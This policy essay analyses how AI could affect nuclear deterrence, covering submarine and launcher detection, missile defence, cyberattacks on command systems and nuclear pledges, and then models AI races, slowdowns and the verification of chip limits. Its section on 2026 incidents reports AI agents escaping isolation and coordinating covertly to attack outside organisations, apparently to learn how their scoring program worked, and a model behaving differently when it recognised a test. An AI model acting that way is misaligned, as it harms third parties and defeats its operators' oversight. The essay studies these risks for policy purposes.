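Governments have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that computers were weakening both methods by making missiles more accurate and sensors much better. They concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

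Critics replied in a letter published by the American Physical Society that better sensors do not prove that weapons are becoming easier to find, because those hiding them also improve their methods, for instance by jamming sensors or attacking satellites. They objected that Lieber and Press had not compared the two sides. The same objection applies to many forecasts about AI, which describe what an attacker could do with it but not what the defender would do in the meantime.

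### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and shipping is making the ocean noisier. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine could still lose its largest cities.

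AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources. Sonar might pick up a sound, a magnetic sensor might detect the steel hull, and a radar satellite might see a slight wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026) adds in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellites shining lasers into the sea could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, though only in clear weather. But he says satellites would reveal a submarine only for a time, and an attacker would need underwater drones to keep track of it.

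Winter-Levy doubts that the drones could do this, because most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and some would have to operate in waters where the rival could destroy them. A navy can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

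From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. China's submarines may be similarly vulnerable today. It has six missile submarines, and if only one or two are at sea at any time, an attacker would have few hidden boats to find. But Chinese submarines usually stay close to home, where Chinese sensors and ships can protect them.

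### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to searching satellite images and intercepted signals for these launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an attacker has pictures to train a model on. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, both of which used to hide the launchers.

The attacker can bombard the whole area a truck could have reached since it was last seen, so it doesn't need the truck's exact position. On open ground, that area grows with the square of both the truck's speed and the time elapsed, so doubling the speed quadruples the area. The attacker can shrink the area by using missiles that arrive sooner. Pimpale says submarine-launched missiles on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, compared with about half an hour for an intercontinental missile.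 Cutting the time by two-thirds reduces the area to a ninth.

Defenders have cheap ways to counter a search for their mobile launchers. They can hang netting over roads, keep launchers in tunnels and build decoy trucks. In a crisis, they could also attack the satellites used in the search. Edward Geist of RAND argues that a defender could use AI to plan such deception, so better AI would help the defender as well as the searcher. The defender would not need the best model to plan it.

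Even an attacker that is very good at finding submarines and mobile launchers may fail to destroy them all. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of eight submarines at sea and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. If the chances are independent, it would destroy everything only about 24 per cent of the time (0.95⁸ × 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The calculation understates the risk because it treats each submarine's chance of being detected as independent, when a breakthrough that exposed one might expose all of them. Redundancy protects a country best when its weapons rely on different ways of hiding. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, would have more to fear from a breakthrough in submarine detection than Russia would.

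### Missile defence and the price of an interceptor

A defence against a large nuclear attack has less than half an hour to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could predict the missiles' paths more quickly and might learn to tell warheads from decoys. To learn this, it would need data on the rival's decoys, which the rival has good reason to hide or falsify during tests.

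Cost has usually been the greater obstacle to missile defence, because decoys are cheaper than interceptors. SIPRI reports an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, Trump's planned system. Winter-Levy cites $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this. He predicts that by the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the design, testing and paperwork could cut the cost of military hardware by about 90%. A country with a large lead could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid today's prices for missiles.

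Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving. He finds that at two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration takes 21 to 22 per cent, and production and services take the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made all research, development and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To bring them down to a tenth, AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80 per cent of production costs. Pimpale says production costs include much desk work and overpriced components, but some of the money pays for materials and manual labour.

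His example supposes that a missile costs $1 million and that the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. But he predicts only a tenfold fall, which would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the rival could still add decoys. A much richer country might pay for the defence anyway. Its rival could then turn to weapons that avoid missile defences, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

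### Cyberattacks on command systems

A country cannot retaliate if its leaders don't know about an attack or can't reach their forces. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including radars, command posts, radio links and satellites that look for the heat of a launch. Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly threaten such systems through cyberattacks, though he finds this danger very hard to assess. Public evidence can show that models find flaws in ordinary software, but not whether they would find any in secret military networks.

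An attacker would probably need to enter a rival's networks well in advance and stay there. If the rival noticed, it might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real target, and any copy it built would be only as accurate as its knowledge of a closely guarded system.

Some states have prepared for the loss of their command systems. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit.

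A cyberattack would therefore be more useful for gaining time than for preventing retaliation by itself. Even a short delay might let other weapons destroy silos and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over warning systems outright, but suggests that one could use flaws found by AI to confuse or delay them. He points to Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence of how well AI now finds such flaws.

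### How fast a defender could adapt

If AI greatly accelerated weapons research, new threats could appear faster than a country could protect or redesign its nuclear forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that these forces change very slowly. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

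An attacker would face delays too. It would have to build and launch satellites, interceptors and drones, and its rival could watch it doing so. The rival could hang nets, build decoys and change its patrols much sooner than it could build a submarine. Better analysis of existing intelligence is more worrying, because it requires no visible construction. A state could suddenly become able to locate its rival's launchers without the rival knowing it needed new countermeasures.

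This danger would be greatest if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Lalwani says such a leap could change her assessment, although the military would still need time to test the new capability and prepare to use it. A president would also have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. After 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its leaders did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

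Even in Pimpale's account, a disarming strike becomes realistic only in the mid-2030s, after years of building. The present lead of about seven months is short by comparison, though it could matter sooner in cyber operations, or if automated research made it much larger.

### Fear can change nuclear forces first

Governments may act long before anyone knows whether AI can find their nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect how much risk a country will take in using AI in its nuclear forces.

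A worried state could build more warheads, disperse its launchers or make them move faster. If it feared losing its communications, it could let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), summarising work by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, notes that the state could also reduce the number of steps before a counterattack. Each measure makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A rival may also see the new weapons as a threat and respond in kind, which is another example of the security dilemma.

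Fear of a rival's AI can make a false alarm more dangerous. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack but also gives a false alarm on one crisis day in 1,000. If a leader thinks the chance of attack on such a day is one in 10,000, an alarm will seem to him only about 9 per cent likely to be real. If reports of a rival's AI breakthrough raise his estimate to one in 1,000, the same alarm will seem about 50 per cent likely to be real, and he might launch even if the breakthrough never happened.

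States already react in this way when they fear that their nuclear forces might not survive an attack. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades because they feared losing them in a first strike, according to Kristensen and Korda. China is now adopting a similar posture. It had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos by 2025 and is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda do not attribute this to AI, but it suggests how China might respond if AI increased its fears.

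Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore advise governments to be careful about describing AI as a race for a wonder weapon. The Trump administration instead talks of "unchallenged" dominance. American officials may mean dominance in markets and computer chips, but a Chinese planner has to consider that they could also mean nuclear weapons.

### AI inside nuclear command

AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war if a government used it in its own command system. Kristensen and Korda assume that states currently use it mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan divides nuclear command into five functions. AI would be most dangerous in three of them: monitoring threats, making decisions and passing on orders.

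In early warning, AI could compare data from many sensors and notice an attack sooner. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that some Chinese researchers expect this to prevent mistakes. But a model can report a pattern that isn't there. An article in *Foreign Affairs* argues that humans must control early warning until engineers can prevent such errors. Real nuclear attacks have been extremely rare, so developers would have to train and test a warning model largely on simulations.

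A model could also support a leader's decisions by listing options, predicting how the enemy would respond to each and recommending one. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. He also fears that a leader with only minutes to decide will choose from the machine's list without considering a compromise missing from it.

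*AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 study, had leading models play opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 threats or other actions at the nuclear level. Threats worked mainly when the model making them had already shown that it would carry them out.

The result is a reason to test such a model much more before letting it advise a president. It does not show what a human leader would do with the advice, and a model may take more risks in a game than it would recommend in a real crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of the many studies of this kind and compares the fear behind them to a familiar film theme.

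Delegating launch decisions goes furthest, because a machine could then act without waiting for a person. No nuclear power has publicly proposed giving a modern AI model authority to launch. A state that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes might still want something like Dead Hand, since automatic retaliation would discourage an attack on its command system. But a false alarm could then start a war with nobody able to stop it.

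A non-nuclear autonomous weapon could start a nuclear crisis. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both countries took steps to avoid escalation. If an AI selected such a target in a war between larger powers, the country attacked might believe that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

### The pledges of 2024 and 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge mattered partly because China had previously spoken only of human control over "relevant weapon systems". Saalman points out that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 went back to that broader phrase. This makes China's position less clear, though it doesn't mean that China has withdrawn the pledge.

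The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. That should include much of early warning as well as the final order. The Trump administration did not publish a new review in 2025, so outsiders can't be sure how it interprets the commitment.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader but less well documented. Bessent said they promised to keep people involved in military decisions, but the Chinese account does not confirm this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

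The Lima statement concerns nuclear weapons, while Bessent's account of the other pledge refers to major military actions without mentioning nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as one. He did not define "major", so it is unclear whether the pledge would allow an AI to choose a radar station as a target or disable a satellite that watches for missile launches.

Such pledges demand little of either president because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his approval. Both can keep the pledges while using AI to detect attacks, choose targets and write the list of options, and neither has to give up any AI models, weapons or chips. Bessent said that the understanding has nothing to do with competition in AI.

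They are also hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but would have to see secret software and procedures to learn whether a person really makes the decision. A general who has 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control, even if he has no time to question it. An operator might also wait until wartime, when no inspector would be present, to switch a system to automatic.

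Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants binding commitments, regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations and independent audits. He also proposes technical barriers to stop an AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Governments would first have to agree on terms, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states generally support human control but have no common definition of it.

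### What follows for a slowdown

If retaliation stays assured, a nuclear power can survive falling behind in AI. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, keeping the limit alone would then be worth 1 rather than −3. A state that preferred mutual restraint would need the probability of its rival complying to be just over one half, instead of more than five in six. The United States could accept more delay than Amodei's rule allows without risking conquest, and China would have less reason to sabotage an American project. But secure nuclear forces would not protect either country from an AI that its owner could no longer control.

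If AI could make a disarming strike possible, both racing and slowing down alone would be much more dangerous. The country behind would have reason to attack data centres or put its missiles on higher alert before the leader was ready to strike. A joint slowdown would be worth more to both countries but harder to agree on. Pimpale points out that a leader has little incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the country behind. It does have some, though, because a frightened nuclear power might launch by mistake.

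Slowing AI could also help preserve deterrence by giving defenders more time. Six months is too short to build a new submarine, but it could be long enough to repair software or build decoys. The two countries could protect deterrence more directly by limiting space-based interceptors or the satellites that search for launchers. Both are visible from the ground or from orbit, so such a limit might be easier to check than one on AI research.

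On present evidence, an AI lead seems unlikely to let either the United States or China disarm Russia in the next few years. It is less certain that China's smaller force would be safe from an American lead, especially if AI research accelerates sharply. An American president who assumed that China could not retaliate would still be taking an enormous risk, because a single surviving submarine could launch a nuclear strike.

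The best evidence would come from each country testing AI against its own forces. A navy could use AI and every available sensor to track its own missile submarines for several weeks while their crews tried to escape. It would be alarming if the AI could track every boat continuously, but an occasional detection would matter little. An army could run the same test with mobile launchers and cheap decoys. Specialists could also use the latest models to attack copies of the command networks, and check whether defenders repaired each flaw before someone could exploit it.

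Governments would keep most of these results secret, since a successful test would reveal a weakness and a failed one might encourage an attack. Outsiders will have to rely on visible signs. The United States plans to launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028, and Golden Dome contracts should show whether interceptors are becoming cheaper than the missiles they must stop. If interceptors stay expensive and underwater drones remain few, Pimpale's forecast will look less likely. Outsiders would see no such signs of a sudden improvement in intelligence analysis or hacking.

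## How a state can weigh losing control of AI against losing the lead

Even a government with secure nuclear forces has to weigh two dangers when it considers slowing AI development. Slowing down may make a loss of control less likely, but it also gives a rival a better chance of building the most powerful systems first.

### Scoring the outcomes

Suppose a state assigns a value of 1 to winning the AI race safely, 0 to a catastrophe in which someone loses control of AI, and *b*, between 0 and 1, to a rival winning safely. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *w* is the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, a policy's expected value is (1 − *p*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*b*).

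In the following example, which uses invented numbers, slowing down halves the risk of catastrophe, but a state that slows alone becomes less likely to win.

| Policy | *p* | *w* | Value if *b* = 0.3 | Value if *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.744 | 0.768 |
| Slow down alone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.711 | 0.792 |
| Slow down together | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.837 | 0.864 |

Racing is better than slowing down alone when *b* is 0.3, worse when *b* is 0.6, and about equal when *b* is 0.47. Two officials could therefore agree on every probability and still want opposite policies because one fears a Chinese victory more. If nuclear deterrence holds, *b* should be higher, since the loser would at least be safe from conquest.

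The answer also depends on how much risk the slowdown removes. With *b* at 0.3, slowing unilaterally is better only if it cuts the risk from 20 per cent to less than about 6. With *b* at 0.6, a cut to 12 per cent is enough. At *b* = 0, where a rival's victory is as bad as catastrophe, no cut is large enough, because even a perfectly safe slowdown would be worth 0.7 and racing 0.72. People who hold that view will therefore find few safety arguments for slowing unilaterally convincing.

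A high risk of catastrophe is a reason to slow down only if slowing down would reduce that risk. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent whatever the state did, racing would be better at every *b* below 1. The state therefore needs to know how much slowing down would reduce the risk, which is much harder to estimate than the risk itself.

The value of *b* depends on what "catastrophe" means. If it means human extinction, most people would presumably consider life under a rival's dominance much closer to victory than to catastrophe, so *b* should be high. If it means a ruined internet that engineers could rebuild in a few years, some governments would prefer it to being dominated, and for them *b* would be negative.

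### How rivalry affects precautions

In this calculation each policy has a fixed risk, but competitors also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are the same as above, except that a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

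If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *e* is how hostile the teams are to each other and *μ* is how much capability matters to the result relative to cutting corners. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile, and more precautions when capability matters more.

The surprising result concerns information. For two teams and *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

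| What each team knows | Maximum enmity (*e* = 1) | Half that enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

In this model, teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting corners, while a team that knows it is well ahead takes as many precautions as it can without losing first place. This is close to Amodei's rule of slowing down by no more than the lead.

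In reality, the team with the highest score does not always win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same payoffs for two states but adds luck. A small advantage counts for more when a parameter called decisiveness, *m*, is higher. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

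More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by skimping on safety. When decisiveness is high, states take more risks if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When decisiveness is low, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer, mainly because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks. In the paper's main example, the effect of this knowledge reverses when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6.

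The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of ignorance. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, but by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. This case was chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so it does not test the model, but it does show that a country can take risks to catch up with a rival that is actually behind.

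In a variation that fits AI better, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its safety depends only partly on its own care. States also become less careful when their rival is less concerned about disasters, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think autocracies are more likely to be. American companies could therefore take fewer precautions because they believed Chinese companies were doing so, even if that belief was wrong.

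### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In these models, states choose their precautions once and cannot make agreements. Whether an agreement would last depends on what a state gains by breaking it. In the first table, with *b* at 0.3, a mutual slowdown is worth 0.837 to a state. If it raced while its rival held back, even certain victory would be worth only 0.8, because of the 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. So it would keep the agreement if it were sure its rival would too. If it expected the rival to race, it would race as well, because racing would then be worth 0.744 and holding back 0.711.

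Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each goes after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. With the numbers above, the state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 47 per cent likely to hold back too.

A small change turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a mutual slowdown reduced the risk only to 15 per cent, it would be worth 0.79. Cheating and winning for certain would be worth 0.8, so the state would cheat even if it trusted its rival to slow down. If *b* were 0.6 and the slowdown still halved the risk, the state would do better to slow down whatever its rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

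Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that supporters of racing make: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, rivals have reason to attack a state's project before it succeeds. An AI that could overwhelm every army would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and it would probably have improved too quickly for them to develop reliable controls. Even if they kept control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds it.

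In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if the chance that its rival does the same is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. But they treat being left behind as only slightly worse than both states racing. If being left behind were worth −7 instead of 0, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.

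In another of their examples, which is less favourable to restraint, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. It would refrain only if an agreement made it more than 90 per cent confident that China would not build one.

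*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as the state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that would harm both sides. *Against racing to AGI* objects to treating the rival's choice as fixed, because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

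*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fits both games into one model. Two states each choose to race or pause, and the result depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm a catastrophe would do and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. If the harm is great enough, both pause. If it is small and the states are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, the result can be a stag hunt, or the leader can pause while the state behind it races to overtake, as the Trump administration expects China to do.

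In this model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, which may make pausing look better than it is. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of experts, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

States and companies can also respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they pace themselves without a regulator, and in the middle range either outcome can sustain itself. Pacing is harder when firms can hide new models, because a firm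 that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information therefore helps in this model, because firms can use it to reward restraint and respond to cheating, whereas in Armstrong's model it mostly does harm.

Transparency has a drawback even then. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, models two firms that each suspect the other will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make stopping less likely, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first. Both models assume that firms maximise profits. The economists think the results might apply to the United States and China, but a government may also care about prestige or ideology.

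A government might also enter a race gradually. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns more in every round by being unsafe, whatever the other player does. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 before losses from accidents. But once the total risk of an accident passes about 13 per cent, both players would do better if they were always safe.

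### The 2026 incidents as evidence

Whether frontier AI is a stag hunt depends largely on *p*, and the best new evidence about *p* comes from the incidents of 2026. METR (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

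According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the 11–13 July attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, or to dismiss it because it did little damage. He describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

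Parrack lists several other incidents from the summer in which OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, used access keys they had found online to collect US Census data, and got into a state parks app in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In one case, a malicious software package written by its Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

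These incidents show that agents can attack outsiders without being told to, that many agents can cooperate in an attack, and that their developer may not notice for days. They were not a full loss of control, because the companies could still stop the agents. A catastrophe would also require agents that could do irreversible harm and that people could not shut down in time.

How much the incidents should change a government's estimate of *p* depends on what it believed before. Suppose it had seen a 50 per cent chance that advanced agents would act against their operators' intentions, and an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if they did. Its estimate of *p* would have been 4 per cent. It should now treat the first event as almost certain, which doubles *p* to about 8 per cent. A government that had always expected such behaviour would have no reason to change its estimate.

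Nobody can calculate an incident rate, because the public does not know how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble. Several of the worst cases happened in hacking exercises, where attacks are more likely than in ordinary office work. But companies may have missed or concealed some incidents. The disclosures come from American laboratories, and the lack of comparable Chinese reports is not evidence that Chinese agents behave better.

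Tests by bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute cannot settle the matter, because a model may recognise a test, as Astra often did, and behave differently. Surveys of researchers are a weak guide to policy because they mostly ask how likely a disaster is, not how much a slowdown would help.

A slower schedule would probably have prevented some of this summer's incidents, because people with more time are less likely to misconfigure an evaluation or leave a message board unmonitored. It is less clear that more time would change why the agents attacked. If training methods keep producing agents that will do almost anything for a better score, a slowdown helps only when researchers use it to find better methods.

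### If the time is wasted or a less careful rival catches up

Sceptics of a slowdown can object that extra time does not make AI safer by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models how the length of the pause needed depends on the speed of safety research. Suppose the best models are three months ahead of what researchers can make safe, and safety research advances half as fast as AI does at full speed. Developers would then have to pause for six months for safety research to catch up, and existing models would remain dangerous during that time. If safety research advanced at a tenth of AI's full speed, the pause would take two and a half years, and if the research stopped too, the pause would achieve nothing.

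Amodei expects researchers to learn a great deal from current models, but that does not show how quickly the risk would fall. A government could make a reduction in risk more likely by requiring companies to move some of the staff and computing power freed by a slowdown into safety work, but it would still have to judge whether the work was succeeding.

The other objection is that careful developers would slow down and careless ones would overtake them. The formula at the start of this section leaves this out because it uses the same chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Suppose a state lowers its own risk to 10 per cent by slowing unilaterally, while a rival that races keeps a risk of 20 per cent. With *b* at 0.6, slowing is then worth 0.774 and racing 0.768, so the advantage of slowing almost disappears. If the rival's risk is 30 per cent, racing is better, at 0.762 against 0.756.

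There may be many such rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. But few of these projects are likely to have the computing power to compete at the frontier, so in the near term this objection is mostly about China.

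A leader may be able to slow down without prompting a follower to take risks. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind, and is either not very capable or only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This supports slowing down by less than the lead, but a leader that overestimated its lead could cause the risk-taking it was trying to prevent.

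Racing can also help a careless rival if American laboratories build powerful models faster than they can secure them. Parrack wants extra time for security to protect the lead, and that time could also keep dangerous systems away from developers who would handle them badly.

The state that slows down could also make its rival safer. In the last example, if American researchers shared what they had learned and cut the rival's risk from 30 to 10 per cent, slowing alone would be worth 0.792 and would again be better than racing. Some discoveries would be easy to share, such as how to detect agents that are communicating in secret. A training method that made agents follow instructions more reliably would be harder to share, because it would also make the rival's AI more useful to its army.

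## Can limits on AI development be verified?

A state that wants both sides to keep a limit still has to judge how likely its rival is to comply. Verification can raise its confidence, but it also reveals information about the state being monitored. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arms to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers that state's security.

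Foreign inspectors who could read every file in an AI company's data centre would learn whether it was training a forbidden model, but they might also learn its training methods. If the company showed them only its electricity bill, its secrets would be safe, but the inspectors would learn very little. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* adds that monitoring can also reveal military targets. Openness about data centres would therefore be risky under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) too.

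Adversaries sometimes accept intrusive checks. In a later book, Vaynman finds that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. States that had expected deception may then risk an agreement with intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings settle for light monitoring. Washington and Beijing distrust each other so much that a limit on AI would probably need intensive verification.

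The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal verification scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Its report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examines five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check that declared computing is what its operator says it is and that nobody is using undeclared chips. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and public information would supplement these. The layers that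 rely on people could give some assurance soon, but it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

### Counting the chips

Production and sales records show how many advanced chips a country should have, so inspectors can look for any that are missing. New chips are the easiest to track because few factories make them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers tracking new chips much easier than finding those that companies have already sold, especially smuggled ones, which may have left no formal records. He also warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

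Manufacturers and data centre operators keep sales records, but nobody has combined them into an international census of chips. Berkeley professors proposing a hardwired pause write in Mint that countries might not sustain it without a comprehensive count of existing chips. Officials could probably begin recording new production within months if manufacturers cooperated. MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days to find existing clusters, which looks optimistic for smuggled chips. The records would also show how many chips each company and army had bought.

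Even a very accurate count could miss enough chips for a large training run. If a country had three million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, the missing 30,000 could be enough if someone had gathered them in one place.

### Satellites and electricity use

Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction, and infrared sensors can detect its heat. A state can do this without its rival's permission, and the rival reveals little beyond what is visible from above. The satellites already exist, so governments mostly need to give this task a higher priority. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to combine such images with intercepted communications, human sources and supply-chain records.

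Small sites are much harder to find. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw nearly 130 megawatts before cooling, while 10,000 draw about 13, which is within the range of an ordinary large factory. *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that governments could probably detect hidden capacity down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner did nothing to conceal it. If the owner did try to conceal it, even a larger site might escape notice. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips inside a building are training a model or answering customers' questions.

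### Sensors in declared data centres

To let others check what its chips are doing, a government would have to declare its data centres and the work done in each. The declaration would reveal the location and size of every site listed. The United States and China have not announced any exchange of such declarations.

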